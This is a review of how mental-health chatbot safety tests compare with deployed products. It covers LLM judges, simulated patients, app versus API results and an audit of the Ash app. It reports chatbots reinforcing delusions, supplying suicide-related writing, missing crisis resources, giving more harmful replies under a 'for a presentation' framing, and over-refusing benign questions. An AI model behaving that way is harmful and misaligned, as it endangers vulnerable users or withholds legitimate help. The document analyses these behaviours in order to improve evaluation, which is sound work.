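Clinicians agree much more when the questions are more specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested this for VERA-MH, the multi-turn test of suicide risk. Six licensed clinicians used a form with 30 defined items to rate 90 simulated conversations, and three of them rated each conversation. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had two people answer seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with psychosis. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of conversations about adolescents' mental health, three clinicians decided which criteria applied and whether the chatbot had met them. They often disagreed about whether a criterion applied, even after calibration sessions.

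The table shows agreement corrected for chance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha or, for Reese and colleagues, Cohen's kappa. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities, each from 1 to 5 | −0.20 to 0.21 |
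| *SAFE-Teen* | Whether criteria applied and the chatbot met them | 0.55 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Five dimensions of safety, using 30 defined items | 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | Seven yes-or-no questions | 0.80 |

Some of the higher agreement comes from rubrics that settle disputes in advance, so raters can apply a rule consistently even if they would not all have chosen it. VERA-MH's rubric marks a chatbot down if it never reminds the user that it is an AI, which is close to Expert C's standard. Expert A could apply that rule reliably while disagreeing with it. Similarly, Reese and colleagues' criteria count against a reply that challenges a delusion as well as one that validates it, so a clinician who favours gentle questioning would have to mark that approach as a fault.

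### Automated judges compared with clinicians

Bentley and colleagues had four language models apply the VERA-MH rubric to the same 90 conversations. Agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 for GPT-4o and between 0.77 and 0.82 for the other three models. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, but comparing these figures favours the models because they were measured against a consensus, which contains fewer errors than one person's ratings.

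For example, suppose three clinicians and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two clinicians agree 82% of the time. The majority of the three is right 97% of the time, so the judge agrees with it 88% of the time, even though the judge is no more accurate than any one clinician. Bentley and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by adding GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater. Overall agreement was then 0.76, so GPT-4o behaved much like another clinician.

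The four judges each missed 16 to 24 of the 106 ratings in which the clinicians' consensus identified high potential for harm, giving sensitivities of 77% to 85%. Agreement was weaker when the simulated user was at lower risk or disclosed less, which is also when a chatbot is most likely to overlook danger. Agreement also varied with the chatbot. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with the newer Gemini 3, although each figure rests on only 30 conversations.

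The validation of VERA-MH covers suicide risk in adults and uses ten user profiles. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and shared training may have raised their agreement. The current version has 100 profiles and a revised rubric, so it needs its own validation.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents MentalBench-100k, a dataset that pairs each of 10,000 counselling messages with one human reply and nine model replies. Three experts with psychiatric training and four automated judges rated all ten replies to 1,000 of the messages on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. The judges' ratings were generally too high, especially for empathy, where their averages were 0.6 to 0.8 points above the experts'.

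The researchers then tested whether each judge's scores differed between models in the same way as the experts' scores, using a form of the ICC that ignores how leniently each rater scores overall. The values were high for quality of guidance (0.85 to 0.95) but lower for safety (0.26 to 0.69).

The safety result is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little difference to detect. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash that ran from 0.08 to 0.87. The study supports the conclusion that these judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, had not yet been proven reliable on safety more strongly than it supports the conclusion that they were unreliable.

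Across 13 healthcare studies, LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of ratings, with a median of 83%, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). Agreement on a rubric for mental health counselling was near the low end, at 73%. Using several judges does not remove an error they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians.

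### Judge error in one patient group

An agreement rate is an average, so it can hide poor agreement within a subgroup. Suppose clinicians and a judge both mark the same 1,000 replies as safe or unsafe, and 50 of the replies are to people with psychosis.

| Replies to | Number | Judge agrees with clinicians | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with psychosis | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 905 | 95.3% |
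| All patients | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The effect of the judge's errors on the chatbot's score depends on their direction. Suppose the clinicians consider 30 of the 50 psychosis replies safe. If the judge passes those 30 and also 15 of the 20 unsafe ones, the chatbot's score for psychosis is 90% instead of 60%. This could happen if the judge rewards warmth and validation even when the reply validates a delusion. If the judge instead passes 8 unsafe replies and fails 7 safe ones, the score is 62%, which is almost right, but a developer who studies the failures will often be looking at replies the clinicians consider safe.

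Finding no failures is also much less reassuring when the judge is like the one that missed 15 of 20 unsafe replies. If a perfect judge finds no failures in 50 psychosis conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%. If the judge catches only a quarter of failures, the limit is about 23%.

Badawi and colleagues' method could not detect such a problem because they averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before calculating agreement. If 30 of the 1,000 conversations involved psychosis and a judge rated every reply to them two points too high, each model's average would rise by only 0.06. Because the rise would be the same for every model, the form of the ICC that ignores a judge's generosity would not change.

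Agreement between judges and clinicians varies within a test. Vowels and colleagues report that K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items overall but on 81.8% of those about exploring the risk of domestic violence. For psychosis, Reese and colleagues found that agreement with the human consensus depended heavily on which model was the judge. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2, and a majority vote of the three did no better than Gemini alone. That study used only 16 patient descriptions.

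Checking a judge on a few cases from each group is not enough. A judge that agrees with clinicians on 70% of psychosis cases still has a 15% chance of matching them on at least nine of ten replies. The danger is greatest when the judge and the chatbot have the same weakness. If neither detects a coded reference to a delusion, the chatbot will respond badly and the judge will give the response full marks.

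### Plausible patients and an implausible population

Simulated patients can also seem realistic individually but be inaccurate as a group. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Patrick Keough asked four low-cost models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to fill in questionnaires as patients. He defined 120 demographic cohorts by combining five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model answered 30 times per cohort for each of two ways of describing the patient, which gave 28,800 responses in total. Keough compared the simulated patients' scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored out of 24, with those from a national survey of US adults.

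Simulated patients in every group with comparison data scored too high, by 2.8 points for those with high incomes and up to 5.5 for those with low incomes. Part of the low-income gap arose because these patients were also described as being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They scored 4.2 points higher than real low-income adults on Medicaid. About 18% of the simulated patients reached 10 points, a common threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

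None of the 14,400 responses for cisgender patients scored 20 or more, the most severe range. About 0.6% of US adults score that high, so at the national rate there would have been about 86 such responses.

Some differences between groups also disappeared in the simulation. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. In the simulation, both groups scored slightly lower than White patients, by amounts compatible with no difference. The simulation did reproduce the lower scores of Asian adults. A researcher who used these patients to study racial disparities in depression could miss disparities that the models failed to reproduce.

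Looking at individual cases would not have revealed any of this. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or a loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients with high scores reported at least one of these to a sufficient degree. If the models had combined symptoms at random, about 90% would have done so.

The study has one author, and no clinicians reviewed the cases. The models filled in questionnaires and did not hold conversations. Keough also told them to answer according to the likely symptoms of each demographic group, which may have discouraged extreme scores. The survey used interviewers for most of the period, and people may admit to fewer symptoms in an interview than in writing. Safety tests also do not usually rely on a model's estimate of how common depression is. In VERA-MH, for example, Belli and colleagues set the number of patients at each level of risk. For such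 tests, it matters more whether simulated patients with the same severity differ from one another as real people do.

### Patients who are too typical

*The Average Patient* (2026) examined this question with 17 models. Two people can have the same PHQ-9 score for different reasons. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. The study therefore compared simulated patients only with real people who had the same total score.

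At totals of 15 to 24, the simulated patients reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, whereas 47% to 62% of real people did. Two responses from the same model differed 3 to 9 times less than those of two real people. The models seemed to give each symptom the level typical of the stated severity. They also exaggerated mild depression. Simulated patients told that they were mildly depressed had a median score of 12, above the mild range of 5 to 9.

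The models answer "not at all" too rarely, a mistake that people faking an illness do not make. In an existing study of post-traumatic symptoms, uninjured students pretended to have been injured to earn a discount on tuition. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total score. The corresponding ratio for the models was at most 0.37.

This uniformity can make a poor clinical tool look good. The researchers had an AI interviewer identify each simulated patient's symptoms. When the patients had symptom profiles from real people, the interviewer classified 96% to 98% of symptoms correctly, while a useless tool that reported every symptom as present would have scored 81%. When the patients were given only a severity level, they had almost every symptom, so the two tools would have scored about the same. Similarly, a chatbot could do well with textbook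 depression but fail people whose depression looks different.

Simulated patients do not always follow their instructions. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated patient disclosed risk matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. When clinicians disagreed with the intended level of suicide risk, they nearly always rated it lower. A score for high-risk patients who disclose little may therefore come partly from simulated patients who were neither high-risk nor reluctant to disclose.

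### The case for simulation

Simulation still avoids putting real patients at risk and gives every chatbot the same test, and the graders are often good enough to make the results useful. Vowels and colleagues report that clinicians agreed with one another on 89.4% of items in K-Bench. The judge's 94.2% agreement with their consensus is therefore a good result, even though a consensus is easier to match than an individual clinician's ratings.

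A single simulated patient can be convincing when designers give the model enough detail. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), experts interviewed patients simulated from structured clinical profiles, and their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews. It matched in 24 of 30 when the model received only the raw case and an instruction to play the patient. Experts flagged errors in 4 of the interviews with structured profiles and 16 of the others.

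Such results show that a simulated patient can portray a given condition, which is what a test needs to reveal a serious failure. If a chatbot encourages a convincing simulated patient to stop taking medication, the developer has a problem to fix, whether or not the other simulated patients are realistic. Estimating how often a chatbot fails a group is harder because the simulated patients must vary in the same ways as real members of that group.

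In *The Average Patient*, giving models the symptom profiles of real survey respondents restored half to two-thirds of the natural variation in interviews. Adding a biography or telling the model that people differ helped much less. Simulated patients could also be checked against real conversations, but the people at highest risk are often missing from the data. Vowels and colleagues, for example, could compare their simulated patients only with real users at no risk, because the original studies had excluded everyone else.

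Some groups have no suitable reference data. Keough's simulated transgender women scored 2.7 points higher for depression than cisgender women, and transgender men scored 3.4 points higher than cisgender men. He found no nationally representative US dataset available to researchers that combined PHQ-8 scores with gender identity, so he could not tell whether the models had exaggerated these differences.

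## From the test to the deployed product

Researchers usually test a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text directly to the model and collect the reply. Most people instead use an app, whose maker may add hidden instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, filters for dangerous messages, and banners with crisis line numbers. The maker can also change any of these, or the model itself, without telling anyone. Unlike test patients, real users leave out important facts and may refuse the help a chatbot suggests.

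Any of these differences can make a product safer or more dangerous than its test scores suggest. Hidden instructions, for example, raised some scores on K-Bench and lowered others. Memory could let a chatbot connect a vague remark with the suicidal thoughts a user mentioned a week earlier, but it could also carry a delusion from one conversation into the next.

### Safety layers around a model

Ash is a chatbot built by Slingshot AI for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two safety systems in the app. The first is the chatbot's own model, which its developers trained to detect risk and offer crisis resources. The second is a separate classifier that takes only the user's messages as input. Its first stage flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks the flags. If the classifier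 confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

Suppose a model fails to offer crisis resources to 5% of users at risk, and a classifier misses 15%. If their errors are independent, 0.75% of users at risk receive no crisis resources (0.05 × 0.15). If the classifier also misses everyone the model misses, perhaps because those users write in slang or code, the figure is 5% and the classifier has not helped. A test of the model alone would measure its 5% failure rate but not how far the two sets of errors overlap.

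Crisis banners can be unreliable. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in 4 of 14 cases that described suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The count covers only banners, and a chatbot can recommend help in its reply without showing one. Moen wrote the article for a company that offers its own app and could benefit from the weaknesses of other products.

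Human intervention may be the most protective layer of a deployed product. When researchers for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* simulated psychiatric crises in two school-based apps, Alongside and Sonar, someone phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A benchmark that scored only the models' replies would have missed that call. Consumer apps designed for mental health were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media attributes the difference to choices about what the AI should do, not to the underlying models.

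### The same model in an app and through the developer interface

In *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. The researchers asked each question 100 times in each chatbot's app and 100 times through its developer interface, and counted how often the chatbot gave the information requested instead of refusing or redirecting the user.

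| Questions | Direct answers, developer interface | Direct answers, app |
|---|---:|---:|
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |

A test through the developer interface would therefore have made the apps look more dangerous than they were. It would have been more accurate for the many smaller products that other companies build on the same interface, which may lack the apps' safeguards. The overall figures are harder to interpret because some questions are harmless, and answering those directly is usually good.

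Apps do not always perform better than the same models accessed through the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in the ChatGPT app and through the developer interface. A language model played users with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into the app by hand. Each model had 14 conversations of 20 turns through each route. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

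GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the app, and referred users to help only about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed slightly more harmful behaviour in the app. Testing only through the developer interface would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The samples were small and the graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours. The researchers used temporary chats, which kept earlier conversations from affecting later ones but prevented them from testing the effect of memory.

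### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

Transluce ran a far larger comparison, testing 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It wrote profiles for 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that a group of over 30 clinical experts had helped define. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear-cut.

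OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the companies scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users connect with other people. But a 36% rate is still dangerous for someone with psychosis, so a recent release date is not enough to show that a chatbot is safe.

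The improvement may be smaller in practice. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface because their makers had removed them from the consumer apps, and Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o, at least, behaved better in the app. Many of the simulated users were also deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages, like SIM-VAIL's scores, do not describe ordinary use.

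OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their developer interfaces. Apart from resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. Transluce looked for different failures from Cantor and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A filter can recognise one dangerous question and block the answer, but it is less likely to catch a chatbot gradually coming to agree that a user has a secret mission, because no single message need contain anything forbidden.

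Models often combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. Axios reports that a model might encourage a user to seek support and still supply the suicide-related writing or delusional story the user had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide the harmful material without expressing concern. However, a test that only checked for a crisis line number would pass these mixed replies.

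If the 50,000 conversations were spread evenly over the 77 variants and 157 users, each variant would have about 650, enough to compare models across all the users. Each pairing of a variant with a user would have only about four, which is too few to compare groups of patients or to show that a given model is safe for one kind of user.

### Updates that change the product

A company can update a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues based their test on the SpiralBench benchmark and compared their results from early October 2025 with earlier SpiralBench results. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the developer interface. By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results had barely changed, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the reversal. A more likely cause is that OpenAI had updated GPT-5 at about that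 time to respond better to people in distress. Anyone who relied on the August result would have overestimated the danger from the October version.

Updates can also weaken a behaviour that no one is measuring. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended seeking help in all 2,550 conversations, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply. A benchmark that scored only first replies would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots.

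Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, nearly always stopping after the first. Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in all five pairs. The average for OpenAI's two pairs fell by about half.

Stopping the recommendation to seek help sooner is not always worse. The four Claude models seldom repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. When the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Nobody yet knows which approach leads more people to accept help. Almost all the chatbots shared the weakness of rarely asking what was stopping the user. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about obstacles such as cost, fear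 or a bad experience.

These conversations ran through the developer interface without hidden instructions, so the apps may behave differently. Every conversation also followed the same script, which gave no age, history or circumstances for the user. A real user might refuse to call a crisis line and explain that their last call ended with police at the door. A chatbot that responded to this explanation would be safer for that person than one that repeated the number, but the script included no such explanation.

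### Twenty thousand real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with real use for a single product, Ash. They first ran four published test sets on Ash and six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. For these tests, they used Ash's conversational model without the classifier or the banner.

| Test set | What the researchers counted | Ash | Other six models |
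|---|---|---:|---:|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 19.1% to 67.6% |
| 30 risky requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | Harmful replies | 6.2% | 17.2% to 52.0% |
| The same requests, plus "This is for a presentation" | Harmful replies | 12.3% | 30.7% to 75.7% |
| Plainly unsafe requests | Appropriate replies | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Repeated attempts to get harmful information | Safe replies | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

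Every model scored nearly 100% on two of the sets, so those sets could no longer distinguish between models. The first set can, but a model with a lower score is not necessarily safer. Ash gave direct answers to only 5% of the least risky questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, while the GPT-5 models always answered them. This could be sensible caution, or it could frustrate a student or a worried parent.

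The excuse about a presentation had a large effect on one topic, suicide and self-harm, where Ash's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10.0%. The test had only ten requests on that topic, each repeated 100 times, so the result may depend heavily on one or two of them.

The researchers then drew a random sample of 20,000 conversations that Ash users had held in September and December 2025. An automated judge evaluated each one four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the others and confirmed risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80, but not in the other three, which involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user had promised to contact another person. In another, the chatbot had calmed the user, who had received crisis resources a week earlier.

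How rare these three failures were depends on the denominator.

| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All conversations in the sample | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Those detected by the classifier or confirmed by clinicians | 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues give 0.38% as the main figure, but its denominator includes 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. The last row is the best measure of how well the model protects users when the classifier fails. It also shows why Ash needs both layers, since the classifier missed at least 80 of at most 536 cases, or 15% or more, and the model caught nearly all of them.

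Failures were much rarer in use than on the tests, where Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of the risky requests. This is partly because every item in that test was risky, while most real conversations were not. The app also had safeguards that the test left out. But the audit also defined failure more narrowly, counting only conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. It would not have counted a failure if Ash had given someone a crisis line number and then agreed that their family would be better off without them.

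### Finding the cases an audit misses

The judge could have overlooked users at risk, and clinicians would then never have seen those conversations. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the researchers acknowledged that their failure rate was therefore a lower bound. They later added a check in which clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided. The clinicians found six involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each.

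By the rule of three, this puts the upper limit on failures at 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean the app failed half of the people who needed help. Calculated directly from the six cases, the upper limit for people at risk is about 39%. To lower that limit to 1%, clinicians would need about 300 such cases, and if 1% of conversations involve risk, they would have to read about 30,000 to find them.

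A method that takes less work is to look where missed cases are likely. In September, clinicians reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged at least once in four readings, a lower threshold than the three flags required in December. None of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags was a failure. This result is reassuring about borderline cases, but it doesn't cover conversations that the judge never flagged.

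Working backwards from a later disclosure could reveal some of those. Suppose 60 users who talked to the chatbot on Wednesday tell it on Friday that they have been suicidal all week. If the judge flagged only 45 of the Wednesday conversations, it may be missing about a quarter of people at risk. Clinicians could then read the other 15 to learn what it missed. One Ash user devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed later messages in this code, though the chatbot understood them. A reviewer who saw only one of those messages might have missed the danger too.

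The sample included only users who had agreed to share their data, and only conversations with at least three messages, so even a perfect search of it would miss some people. It would miss someone who wrote once, received a bad reply and closed the app. The audit also did not cover psychosis, mania or eating disorders.

The main results are not broken down by age, ethnicity or diagnosis, so a high failure rate in one subgroup could go unnoticed. If 5% of the 80 confirmed cases involved people with psychosis, that would be four cases. All three failures could have been among those four, a failure rate of 75%, without changing any of the published figures.

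Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit. Some of the revisions make the paper more rigorous. The first version described the three failures more as edge cases than as true misses, while the revised version counts all three as failures and includes the check of 600 conversations.

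### From percentages to people

ChatGPT has far more users than Ash, so even rare problems affect many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Kirgis and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for the same month. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent (800 million × 0.0015), and about 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may be in both groups, so adding the two numbers could count them twice.

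The estimates are also very sensitive to errors in detection. Suppose OpenAI's system misses 20% of users at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, and OpenAI has not corrected for either error. Most of the 1.2 million flagged users would then not be at risk, and the true number at risk would be about 500,000. If the system wrongly flags only 0.01%, the true number would be about 1.4 million. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly.

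Estimating how many people receive a poor response also requires the failure rate in ordinary conversations with users at risk. OpenAI instead reports results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, where its updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, and on a similar set about psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms, where it did so 92% of the time. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it says the error rates do not represent average use. The 9% failure rate therefore cannot be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate how many people receive a poor response each week.

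For real traffic, OpenAI reports only the relative improvement over the August version of GPT-5. Comparing this with the improvement on its tests shows how well the tests predicted the improvement in real use.

| Topic | Failures on the test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
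| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test estimated the improvement in real use well for suicide and self-harm but overstated it for the other two topics. For people with psychosis, more than a third of the earlier failures remained in real use, although the test alone might suggest that the update had almost solved the problem.

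A relative reduction also doesn't show how many people are affected. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people at risk of suicide each have one relevant conversation a week, they would receive 42,000 poor responses a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. OpenAI could show which is closer by publishing the absolute rate, with the results for each group of users.

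### Users who leave things out

A safe model can still fail if the user leaves out necessary information or does not act on its suggestions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of general medicine. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used whatever source they preferred.

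| | Relevant condition identified | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not accept a correct suggestion from the chatbot. Losses at each step can compound. If 60% of users mention the decisive symptom, the model interprets it correctly 95% of the time, and 70% of users accept the answer, only about 40% reach the right conclusion (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7).

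The participants were acting out written cases, and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. But the problem could be worse in mental health care, where people have stronger reasons to hold back. A teenager who fears the chatbot will alert his parents may say he can't sleep but not that he has written a suicide note. Someone in a manic episode may not see a lack of sleep as a symptom.

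### Which way a test errs

A test overstates danger when its cases are harder than those in ordinary use, or when the product has safeguards that the test left out. It understates danger when real users disclose less than test patients, persist longer or refuse help, or when an update has made the model worse. The result also depends on what counts as failure, because a product can do well at providing crisis resources and badly at responding to delusions.

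The same test can overestimate a chatbot's failure rate for one group of users and underestimate it for another. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of hard conversations and 5% of easier ones, and a fifth of the test's conversations are hard. It then fails in 12% of the test's conversations. If only 2% of all users' conversations are hard, its failure rate in use is 5.7%, about half the test result. But if 60% of conversations with psychotic users are hard, its failure rate for that group is 26%, more than twice the test result.

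## What evidence would support a safety claim for a subgroup

A company that calls its chatbot safe for adults with psychosis is making a claim about how often the chatbot seriously harms them. To test the claim, someone has to define serious harm and decide what rate would be too high. Safety benchmarks seldom do both. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks covering AI safety in general. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests, and 166 (79%) give a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

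The review also found just five benchmarks on well-documented problems that safety tests usually ignore, such as unequal harm to vulnerable groups. Some mental health tests do better, including VERA-MH, which grades potential harm and scores whole conversations.

### Weighting failures by frequency

Yu and colleagues propose adjusting a benchmark's failure rates for how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

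calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, so the first term is its failure rate. Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The researchers applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. They took the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries. The table gives the results per million queries.

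| Category | Failure rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content do not match the formula unless one swaps the two prevalences, which is probably what happened. As printed, violent content is nearly ten times as frequent as sexual content, but the correct figures make sexual content about six times as frequent as violent content. The paper's appendix also ranks sexual content higher.

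Self-harm ranks last either way. By the recomputed figures, a failure on self-harm is about 820 times rarer than one on sexual content, so a developer looking only at frequency would have little reason to work on it. The formula also counts every refusal as a success, even though refusing to talk to a suicidal person can leave them without help.

Yu and colleagues distinguish frequency from risk, and in a fuller version they also multiply by severity. The invented figures below show how much severity can matter. Each harm weight is a judgement about how bad one failure of that kind is.

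| Conversation about | Share of use | Failure rate | Share of all failures | Harm weight | Share of total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday stress | 95% | 2% | 87% | 1 | 27% |
| Depression | 4.93% | 5% | 11% | 10 | 34% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 40% | 1% | 100 | 39% |

Halving the failure rate for psychosis and mania would lower the unweighted overall failure rate only from 2.17% to 2.16%, even though those conversations are the largest source of harm when the harm weights are applied.

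Even with severity weights, total harm across all users is unsuitable for judging safety in one group because it depends on the group's size. If half as many people had psychosis, the group's share of total harm would fall, but the chatbot would be just as dangerous to each of them. A claim about a subgroup should therefore leave out the size of the group. It can still weight questions by how often people in the group ask them, such as how often people with psychosis ask about medication or whether a neighbour is watching them.

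Some safety researchers object to this kind of calculation altogether. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI failures come from complex interactions between people and technology, so multiplying probabilities can give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that failures in nuclear power and aviation also come from such interactions, and engineers there still use these estimates to compare orders of magnitude, then add safety margins.

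### A trial benchmark for US adolescents

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark to try out their recommendations, using mental health scenarios about American teenagers. In some prompts the teenager states the problem directly, and in others it emerges indirectly, in a role play or over several turns. An automated judge scored replies on five dimensions of therapeutic skill. It gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, which is compatible with a true rate between 59% and 88%.

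To estimate how many teenagers each chatbot might affect, the researchers multiplied four numbers:

monthly conversations = young people who ask AI for mental health advice × conversations per month × chatbot's share of users × prevalence of the problem

They took the first number, 5.4 million, from a survey and assumed the second. They multiplied the result by the severity of each scenario and by how far the replies fell short of good practice. Severity came from an existing clinical scale, whose four levels experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

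In the test, 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent received replies that showed too little empathy or understanding. The researchers estimate that this amounts to about 100,000 conversations a month, but that count depends heavily on assumptions. Prevalence, for instance, came from a survey of how many teenagers have each problem, but a teenager who has attempted suicide might discuss it with a chatbot every night or never.

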